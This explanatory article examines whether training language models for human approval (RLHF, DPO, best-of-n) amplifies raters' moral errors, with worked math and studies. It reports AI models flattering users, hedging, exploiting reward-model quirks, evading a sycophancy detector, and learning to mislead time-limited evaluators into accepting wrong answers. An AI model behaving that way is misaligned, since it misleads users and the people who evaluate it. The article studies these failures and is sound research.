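# Whether optimizing for human moral approval amplifies human moral errors

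## Imitating moral judgments and optimizing for moral approval

A large language model writes text by predicting how a passage continues, one word or word fragment at a time. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training. They can train it to copy example answers that people have written. They can also have people judge the model's answers, then train it to produce answers people will approve. Either way, the model learns its moral judgments from people, including their mistakes. One argument in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, is that training for approval makes these mistakes worse because it in effect searches for whatever wins approval, which can include flattery, evasion and displays of virtue.

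The distinction between imitation and approval predates today's chatbots. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) described a scheme in which a model learns to copy an overseer, then a variant that replaces the "imitation signal" with an "approval signal", so the model learns to produce whatever the overseer rates highly.

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she cancelled on a friend's birthday dinner an hour beforehand, claiming to be ill when she wanted a quiet night in. The friend found out and now won't answer her messages. The user asks whether she did wrong. A frank answer is that she did, because she lied and cancelled at the last minute, and that she owes her friend an apology. A soothing answer is that nobody should apologize for looking after herself and that a real friend would understand. If the assistant gives that answer because she is the one asking,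 it is moral sycophancy. An evasive answer, which researchers call hedging or indirectness, is that these situations are complicated and only she can know.

### Copying what people write

The user's message is the prompt, *x*, and the assistant's reply is the response, *y*. A policy, written π(*y* | *x*), is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. In imitation, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write responses to many prompts, and training makes those responses more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using this method for the first step of building OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and trained the language model GPT-3 on example answers to some 13,000 prompts.

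A model that perfectly imitates human writers gives each answer about as often as they do, so it makes their errors at about the same rate. If seven in ten writers would give a user the frank answer and three would give the soothing one, the model gives the soothing one about three times in ten.

Developers seldom stop at imitation. Good written answers are expensive, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and qualities such as tone or politeness don't have a single correct response. Most people also find it far easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

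### Training for approval

Preference training exploits that ease. Raters see several responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer; Ouyang and colleagues had theirs rank between four and nine at a time. From these choices the developers fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The usual way to connect the numbers with the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

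$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater who sees prompt *x* prefers response *y*<sub>w</sub> (the "winner") to response *y*<sub>l</sub> (the "loser"). The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the winner's reward rises above the loser's. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. If 75 raters in 100 prefer the soothing answer to the frank one, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 75/25, about 1.1 in favor of the soothing answer. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, because the probabilities depend only on the gaps between rewards.

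The formula also assumes that all raters share one scale of quality. That is a strong assumption in moral matters, and the formula averages together the judgments of people whose values differ.

Next the developers train the policy to earn high predicted reward without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

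Here ρ is the distribution of prompts, 𝔼 denotes an average, and π<sub>base</sub> is the starting policy, typically the one that imitation produced. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(*y* | *x*)/π<sub>base</sub>(*y* | *x*)] over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they diverge. A larger β means stronger optimization because it reduces the weight of the KL penalty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this convention. Ouyang and colleagues use β for the weight of the penalty, so their large β means weak optimization.

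Suppose a policy starts out soothing 30% of the time and frank otherwise. Switching to soothing every time would raise the average reward by 0.7 × 1.1, or about 0.77, at a KL of log(1/0.3), or about 1.2. With β = 1, the KL penalty exceeds the gain in reward, but with β = 4 the penalty falls to 0.3, which is less than the gain. Liu and colleagues warn that without any penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

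The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, drops the separate reward model. It uses the solution of the objective above to rewrite the Bradley-Terry formula in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then fits the policy directly to the raters' choices.

Developers can also optimize for approval without further training. In best-of-*n* sampling, they draw *n* responses from an unchanged policy, score each with the reward model, and return the one with the highest score. Here *n* plays the role of β. Suppose a policy produces a soothing answer 30% of the time and the reward model always ranks that answer first. With four draws, the soothing answer is returned about 76% of the time. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) applied this method with the preference model (another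 name for a reward model) used to train Anthropic's Claude 2, and some forms of sycophancy increased as the selection grew stronger.

### Two ways for approval to go wrong

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish what the developers truly want from a response, what human evaluators say about it, and what the training reward predicts they would say. The evaluators' judgments can differ from what the developers want, and the reward can mispredict those judgments.

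Human approval can differ from true quality because raters make errors. Suppose a rater has a minute to choose between a soothing answer and a frank one. She reads the user's account of the dinner, finds the soothing answer kind and picks it. She would have picked the frank one if she had also read the friend's messages. Ouyang and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their own data. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin when a cannonball hits it at high speed (most likely it explodes). They had told their labelers to reward epistemic humility, and they thought the labelers might also have rewarded hedging, which the reward model then learned to favor.

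Reward-model error is the difference between what humans approve of and what the reward model predicts they will approve of. For example, if raters tended to like answers that mentioned "healthy boundaries", the reward model may give a top score to an answer that repeats the phrase in every line, which no rater would like. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a more extreme case, in which models repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model's training gives those tokens a high score.

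More data reduces random error in the fitted rewards but does not correct systematic error in the raters' choices. In standard statistical theory, the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times the data halves it. But the fitted rewards converge on what the raters choose. Shapira and colleagues analyze a reward model with unlimited data and find that a systematic bias in the raters' choices remains. In the dinner example, a million more comparisons would pin down the 1.1 in favor of the soothing answer to several decimal places, but the fitted rewards would still favor that answer.

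The promise is limited even for reward-model error. Liu and colleagues point out that a trained policy can move toward responses that were rare or absent when the raters made their comparisons, and a reward model that is accurate on average may be badly wrong on those responses. A reward model's raw accuracy is also hard to interpret. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of its training labelers 72.4% of the time and those of labelers it had not learned from 69.6% of the time. The training labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so these accuracies are better than they sound.

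Rater error shrinks, if at all, when developers change who rates or what they ask raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an automated grader to find users' invalid moral and interpersonal claims in three sets of human comparisons. They calculated the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models. It was +3.4 in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where crowdworkers act as the user, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to study diverse values. So raters don't favor undeserved reassurance in every dataset, and an argument that assumes they always do has a false premise.

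### What would count as evidence

The claim under examination is that a policy trained to win approval gives morally worse responses, averaged over prompts, than one trained only to imitate, and that optimizing for approval causes the difference. Moral quality here is judged by some better standard than quick approval. Raters' blind spots don't establish the claim, because the people who write example answers have blind spots too. A flattering chatbot doesn't prove it either, since the chatbot may have learned to flatter by imitation.

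Preference training could plausibly reduce moral errors if people recognize good judgment more reliably than they produce it, because it would filter out mistakes that imitation copies. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of its imitation-trained counterpart in 73.4% of comparisons. But that figure measures approval, which both sides expect preference training to increase.

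A full test therefore needs three things. First, approval has to increase with optimization strength, or else the training did not do what the argument supposes. It matters whose approval the experimenters measure, because predicted reward can climb while actual raters grow unhappy. In that case the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model, and people can at least see the bad answers and reject them. Second, quality has to fall by an independent reference standard. Rising approval with falling quality is overoptimization, which Lambert distinguishes from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy can keep earning high scores on new prompts, because the fault is in what the score measures. Third, the test needs an imitation baseline, ideally the same model just before preference training began.

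Few developers publish the model they trained by imitation before optimizing it for approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) could compare models before and after that step in *Don't Blame The Preferences* because they chose three model families whose developers had released a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each stage of training. Even the earlier model is not a clean baseline if an assistant already trained for approval wrote its examples, because imitating them will copy the effects of that training.

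Wen and colleagues came close to running the full test in a non-moral setting. They trained a model to imitate human answers and arguments about long reading passages, then trained it further against a reward model. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. With a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. With one built for the task itself, approval rose by 6.0 points, again with little gain in correctness, and evaluators were fooled more often. On questions the model got wrong both before and after the extra training, they accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before it and 65.1% after. Correctness stalled rather than fell, so the experiment supports a weaker claim than the one at issue. It also relied on an answer key from several readers working without a time limit, and the birthday dinner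 case has no such key.

### Standards in place of moral truth

Counting how often a model sides with its users is not an adequate substitute. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that agreement is a failure only when the situation calls for correction. If the user had really been ill, "you did nothing wrong" would have been the right answer.

The closest equivalent to Wen and colleagues' answer key is considered judgment, meaning what people think of each response when they have the full facts, plenty of time and no stake in the dispute. These judgments are expensive to collect, and thoughtful people still disagree about a great deal. Any prejudice that people still hold after reflection will also be part of the standard.

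An easier check is to have the model judge the other party's account as well. Yang and colleagues used 1,591 pairs of posts in which the second post retells a conflict from the opposite side, and counted a model as sycophantic when it absolved both tellers. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats this as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, on the ground that favoring both opponents requires inconsistent moral judgments. It usually does, but two decent people can fall out over a misunderstanding, and a model that may answer only "at fault" or "not at fault" fails the test if it absolves them both. The test also gives a perfect score to a model that blames everyone who asks. Finally, the retelling has to keep the facts fixed, which is hard when each side would naturally leave different things out.

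Consistency under rewording is a weaker requirement. The experimenter keeps the facts and changes the phrasing, for instance by having a bystander ask whether the woman wronged her friend. If the verdict changes, it depends on something other than the deed. A consistent verdict may still be wrong.

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and strangers judge who was in the wrong. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the top comment as a proxy for the truth in 4,000 posts, half of which had a verdict against the poster. One poster had left bags of trash on a tree branch in a park without bins. The top comment found the poster at fault because visitors to a park without bins are expected to carry their trash home, while OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Half theverdicts favored the poster, so a model could not score well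 by condemning everybody. Still, the commenters are self-selected and hear only one side, and the top comment is also a product of approval, since it is chosen by votes, though these come from strangers who have no particular reason to spare the poster's feelings.

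## Why selecting for approval can magnify raters' errors

The worry about training for approval grew out of a more general problem with choosing by estimate. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one that is overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when the estimates have no bias. In their example, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who trusts it can expect to be disappointed by that amount. With sixteen options, the figure would be about 1.8.

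If every estimate is equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, even though it can turn out worse than estimated. Choosing that option does real harm when the estimates of bad options are noisier than those of good ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, gave an example in Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*. Five actions are each worth $10, and their estimates are typically off by $2. Five others each lose $20, and their estimates are typically off by $100. The action with the highest estimate is then a losing one about nine times in ten.

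Yudkowsky combined this with Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control. He called the result Goodhart's Curse: optimizing hard for a stand-in for human values tends to select outcomes that the stand-in rates too highly. This can happen without malice, because overrated outcomes are unusually common among those with very high scores. He distinguished V, what people truly value, from T, the target that designers formally specify, and U, the system's current estimate of T. In preference training, the gap between U and T is reward-model error, which shrinks as the system learns more. The gap between T and V is rater error, which further learning doesn't reduce.

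He also conceded that nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse. Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, had pointed out a case where it does little damage. If a measure and the value behind it rise together and follow a joint bell curve, choosing the option with the highest measure is still the best way to get a high value. Garrabrant began sorting the mechanisms in *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types. In the regressional type, the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. In the extremal type, selection reaches extreme cases where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds, as when a reward model scores a response that repeats "healthy boundaries" in every line. In the causal type, someone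 changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher rewrites the grades. In the adversarial type, an agent with its own goals games the measure, like the people in a story about colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Rater error fits best under a case that Manheim and Garrabrant discuss in passing, the "ignored additional cause", in which the measure depends on both the goal and something else. Approval depends on how good the advice is and how pleasant it is to hear, so selecting for approval selects for both.

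Paul Christiano, who later helped to develop RLHF, raised the problem for approval in particular. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano was hopeful about this design because Hugh can, hypothetically, spend far longer rating an action than he could spend choosing one himself, and can use assistants and hindsight. Christiano also expected that if Hugh rated carelessly, Arthur would behave carelessly but wouldn't work against Hugh. But Christiano warned that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he didn't understand them, and that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find and take those actions. Ordinary preference training also maximizes approval, but without most of the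 long deliberation that Christiano's design assumes.

### How optimization reweights responses

For one common form of training, Shapira and colleagues worked out the kind of condition that Yudkowsky said was missing. They start from the training objective given earlier, predicted reward minus a KL penalty. If training finds the true optimum, the resulting policy is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big].$$

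Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one again. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for *r* and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy π, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z-\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

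The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π<sub>β</sub>, because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions.

β multiplies the reward here. Some papers instead use β for the weight of the penalty, and their β of 0.1 corresponds to a β of 10 here.

Now take any trait of a response and call it *g*. For flattery, meaning moral sycophancy, let *g* be 1 if the response has it and 0 if it doesn't. The average of *g* under the new policy is the starting policy's average of *g* times *e*<sup>βr</sup>, divided by *Z*. Subtracting the old average of *g* leaves

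$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}.$$

Since *Z* is always positive, optimization increases a trait exactly when the trait's covariance with the weight *e*<sup>βr</sup> is positive among the starting policy's responses. The covariance is positive when responses with more of the trait tend to have larger weights. Shapira and colleagues prove this for any trait and any reward, so the formula covers flattery, hedging, honesty and spelling mistakes.

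For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{change in share}=\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}.$$

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the starting share of responses with the trait, *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share without it, and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> are the average weights in the two groups. Flattery grows if flattering responses have the larger average weight. When β is small, the change in the trait's share is close to β*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>0</sub> times the difference between the two groups' average rewards, so the sign of that difference alone determines whether flattery grows or shrinks.

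The factor *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>0</sub> is zero for a policy that always or never flatters. Optimization in this idealized form only redistributes probability among responses that the starting policy could already give. Shapira and colleagues infer that a policy that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is largely safe from amplification. This inference holds under weak optimization but is less reassuring under strong optimization, because the reward weighting can make a small starting share large. If a policy flatters 1% of the time and flattery has a reward advantage of 0.5, flattery's share is still under 2% at β = 1 but reaches 60% at β = 10.

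Best-of-*n* sampling follows a similar rule. Let *U*(*y*) be the fraction of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than *y*. A response wins when it beats the other *n* − 1 draws, and the chance of that is *U*(*y*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. The change in any trait is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\,U^{\,n-1}\big).$$

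A trait becomes more common if it is overrepresented among the top-ranked responses. Selection depends only on rank, so a tiny but perfectly consistent advantage has as much effect as a large one.

### A worked example

Suppose the people who write example answers flatter in 20% of them, and a model copies this perfectly. Suppose also that raters pick a flattering answer over a frank one 62% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. For simplicity, assume that all flattering answers have one reward and all frank answers have another. Optimization then multiplies the odds of flattery by *e*<sup>0.5β</sup>. The right-hand column gives the result when raters instead pick the frank answer 62% of the time.

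| | Share of flattering answers if raters pick flattery 62% of the time | Share if raters pick frankness 62% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 20% | 20% |
| β = 1 | 29% | 13% |
| β = 5 | 75% | 2% |
| β = 10 | 97% | 0.2% |

The people in the left-hand column have only a mild majority preference for flattery. More than a third of the votes go to the frank answer, and people write frank answers four times out of five. Yet strong optimization produces a model that almost always flatters, because it turns that mild preference into a nearly universal practice. The reward model in this example predicts the raters' choices perfectly, so the whole rise in flattery comes from rater error.

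Best-of-16 sampling can have just as large an effect. If flattering answers always score higher, the sampler returns a frank one only when all sixteen draws are frank. The probability of that is 0.8<sup>16</sup>, or just under 3%, so the sampler returns flattery 97% of the time. In practice the figure would be lower, because the rewards of the two groups would overlap.

The two columns differ only in the direction of the raters' preference. Optimization does better than imitation where people judge better than they act, but worse where their judgments share a bias. In this simple case, judging better means picking the better answer more than half the time, whatever the raters' own conduct is like. Suppose people flatter in 60% of the answers they write but choose flattery in only 45% of comparisons. Optimizing for their approval at β = 5 cuts flattery from 60% to about 35%. If they chose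 flattery in 55% of comparisons, that would still be less often than they write it, but optimization would raise the share to about 80%.

The example also makes imitation look slightly better than it is, because it assumes the model copies people perfectly. In *Against mimicry*, published on Arbital, Christiano grants that a perfect copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do", which rules out most catastrophes. But he describes a person who tries to stack blocks, succeeding in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocking them over the rest. A robot that needs ten seconds to stack the blocks can't reproduce a quick success, but it can reproduce a failure almost exactly. By several natural measures of similarity, its best imitation is to fail every time. A weak language model might have the same problem with moral advice if it could reproduce comforting phrases more easily than the careful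 reading behind a frank answer. Then imitation would magnify errors too, and the 20% baseline would be too generous. Christiano concluded that it was sensible to fall back on maximizing something, such as a rater's score, though he still wanted to avoid some of the problems with doing so.

Real answers within a group also differ in reward, so the strength of optimization can determine whether flattery becomes more or less common. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case. With numbers chosen for illustration, suppose every flattering answer has a reward of 1. Of every 100 frank answers, 99 have a reward of 0, and one is so tactful and clear that it has a reward of 2. Flattery starts at 20% of answers and peaks at about 56% near β = 2.3. It is back to 20% by β = 4.6 and has almost disappeared at β = 10, where the rare excellent frank answer dominates. Conversely, a few exceptionally charming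 flattering answers can make flattery more common under strong optimization even though frank answers have the higher average reward, so a developer who checks only a lightly optimized model could be falsely reassured. How much such extremes matter in practice depends on the shape of the errors, which experiments on overoptimization have measured.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Optimization amplifies a reward gap but doesn't create one. To trace the gap back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting response, because comparisons between two agreeing responses can't show whether raters prefer agreement to correction. For each mixed pair, they convert the probability *P* that raters choose the agreeing response to log-odds, log[*P*/(1 − *P*)]. They measure the raters' bias, *B*, as the average of these log-odds over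 mixed pairs.

If a single scale of quality can explain all the raters' choices, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, and the reward model has unlimited data, the average reward gap equals *B*, so weak optimization will increase agreement when *B* is positive. If the formula fits imperfectly, the gap can be smaller than *B*, but it is at least *B* − ε/[δ(1 − δ)], where ε is the average error in the model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and every actual and predicted probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. For example, if the probabilities lie between 0.2 and 0.8 and the average error is two percentage points, the shortfall is at most 0.125, so a bias of 0.5 would still produce a gap of at least 0.375.

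Because *B* averages log-odds, its sign can disagree with the majority vote. Suppose four in five flattering answers are subtle and beat a frank answer 65% of the time, while the rest are so gushing that they win only 5% of the time. Flattery then wins 53% of all comparisons, but *B* is about −0.09 because a heavy loss counts for more than a narrow win. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible even when raters prefer agreement in nearly all pairs.

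In this example, however, flattery declines only while β is below about 0.1. Above that, few gushing answers remain and subtle flattery becomes more common. At β = 5, flattery has risen from 20% of answers to about 82%, slightly more than in the simpler example above. Raters who dislike crude flattery may therefore end up with a model that is better at flattering them.

### Why more raters don't remove a shared bias

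Adding raters, like adding comparisons, cancels out only independent mistakes. Some raters enjoy a warm tone and others find it cloying. If these preferences average out to zero, 1,000 raters choosing between two equally good answers will usually split within about three points of even. But if raters on average lean three points toward the warmer answer, because kind words are pleasant to read even when they are meant for someone else, its share of the vote will settle at 53%, and adding more raters won't bring it back to 50%.

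Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) set out the arithmetic in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They hypothesize that raters who work for long periods under stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional validation. If a fraction *f* of the labels come from raters in that state, and the state shifts their choices by δ, the overall preference moves by *f*δ. Shifting a fifth of the labels by 15 points gives the three points above. Moving from 50% to 53% adds only 0.12 to the reward gap, but at β = 10 this multiplies the odds of the favored answer by about 3.3. A policy that initially flattered in 20% of responses would then flatter in about 45%.

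A bias that many raters share is different from correlation among raters. Raters who work for one company, on one schedule, with the same upsetting material, may make mistakes together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, their votes carry as much information as those of about 48 independent people. In their model, this correlation doesn't change the average shift but makes it harder to detect. With 48 independent votes, chance often moves the result by more than ten points, which would hide a three-point bias. Throwing out raters who disagree with the majority wouldn't help, since a shared bias makes people agree. These figures are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit but have not measured the effect in any company's raters.

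Raters might share a leaning toward the user's side because they favor supportive, face-saving answers even when they don't share the user's belief, as Shapira and colleagues suggest. They might also hold the same belief and prefer answers that agree with them. This second explanation should matter most when the same person writes the prompt and rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such data produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent people, but they don't test this. The comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyzed fit the conjecture only loosely. As it predicts, there is a strong tilt toward agreement in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own questions. The tilt is much weaker in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers also rated replies to their own prompts, though a crowdworker playing a user has less pride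 at stake than someone with a real quarrel. Studies of personal conflicts have measured whether raters lean this way on moral questions in particular.

### An experiment with factual questions

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using general-knowledge questions to which a user had attached a mistaken belief. One asked whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and added that the user thought so but wasn't sure. In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 128 responses, 64 under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first and correct mistakes. The researchers scored all the responses with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

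The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and on a slightly larger share when the user challenged an earlier answer. The share was similar across three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, so using a larger one did not solve the problem.

The researchers then divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-*n* sampling to a different, imitation-trained model. As *n* grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on those where it favored correction. This result was partly guaranteed, because they selected responses with the same reward model they had used to measure the tilt. But they had measured the tilt on responses that another model was instructed to write, so the main finding is that it carried over to responses the imitation-trained model wrote without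 such instructions.

These results support the mechanism more than they support general pessimism about approval. On most prompts the reward favored correction, and there the same optimization made the model less sycophantic. But a version of the second model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the imitation-trained version. The number of prompts where the reward favored sycophancy can't explain this by itself. Larger reward gaps on those prompts could explain it, as could a difference between the public reward models and the one that version's developers used.

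Shapira and colleagues also note that style may confound their results. An instruction to support the user tends to produce an encouraging style, while an instruction to correct the user may produce a stiffer one. Some of the measured gap could therefore reflect a preference for encouragement or confidence rather than for agreement. The researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment.

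The larger limitation here is that the questions are factual. The theorem holds for any trait, so it applies unchanged to moral advice, but the 30% to 40% figure does not carry over. A rater can look up what happens to muscle, and a reward model may have learned it in training. In the birthday dinner case, the rater has only the user's account of what she did, which could make the tilt toward agreement stronger. The tilt could also be weaker if raters are stricter about how people should treat their friends than about trivia.

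### Penalizing agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that leaves the raters alone and changes the reward. On prompts where the user's stance is mistaken, subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,A(x,y),\qquad \lambda=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}.$$

*A* is 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> are the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses, as before. The penalty is zero if training would not have increased agreement. Otherwise it is just large enough to return agreement to its starting rate. In the worked example λ is 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and keeps flattery at 20% for every β. Among policies no more sycophantic than the starting policy, the one trained with this penalty is the closest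 in KL divergence to what ordinary preference training would have produced, so it should preserve most of the training's other gains. The paper also describes a single penalty for all prompts, since a separate λ for each is impractical.

The correction is guaranteed only to prevent sycophancy from rising, so a model that learned to flatter by imitation will go on flattering at the same rate. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-*n* sampling.

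This approach depends on a detector that can recognize agreement during training, such as another language model acting as a judge, a small purpose-built classifier, or a probe that reads the policy's internal activity. Shapira and colleagues expect any such detector to be noisy, because users often imply their views without stating them, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a soft endorsement. The policy may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. In the worked example, with a detector that misses one flattering answer in ten, flattery rises from 20% to about 35% at β = 5. At β = 10 it reaches about 80%, nearly all of it the kind that the detector misses.

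The penalty is harder to apply to moral questions than to trivia, because it is meant only for cases where the user is wrong, and somebody has to know which cases those are. The question about muscle and fat has a known answer. For the woman who cancelled on her friend, deciding whether to penalize "you did nothing wrong" requires first deciding whether she did anything wrong, which is the judgment the raters were supposed to provide. Penalizing agreement with every user would remove the need for that judgment, but it would also push the model to find fault with people who had done nothing wrong.

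## Overoptimization measured with a model standing in for the raters

In the worked example of flattery, the reward model predicted the raters perfectly, but real reward models also make mistakes of their own. To test the effect of optimizing against such a model, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a range of policies to summarize Reddit posts. They optimized some much harder than others against the same reward model, then asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization people liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

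Tracing this rise and fall precisely would have taken a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a model. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized imitation-trained GPT-3 policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which played no part in the optimization.

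One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" among ten draws and a remark about the swirling winds of a tornado among a thousand. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 between the two, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, but the gold score averaged over many prompts followed a smooth curve.

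### The fitted curves

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, and count the starting policy's gold score as zero. The gold score *R* then follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The coefficient *a* sets the early gain and *b* the later loss. Each method has its own pair, and the values depend on the proxy. (Gao and colleagues write α and β, but β already stands for optimization strength here.) The researchers chose these forms because they fit the data, not because a theory predicted them, and the reinforcement learning form can't be right near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. However, they settled on the best-of-*n* form using data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

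For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With the illustrative values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the curve has the following values.

| Draws (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The slope of the curve is *a* − 2*bd*, so the curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), which is 2 here, and its height there is *a*²/(4*b*), which is 1. For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at *d* = *e*<sup>*a*/*b* − 1</sup>.

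A model can be badly overoptimized and still do better than the imitation-trained model it came from. In the table, 60,000 draws give a worse result than 147 but a slightly better one than four. The best-of-*n* curve returns to zero, the imitation-trained model's level, only at four times the KL divergence of the peak, which in this example would take about 24 million draws. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. A falling curve alone therefore doesn't show that training for approval was a mistake.

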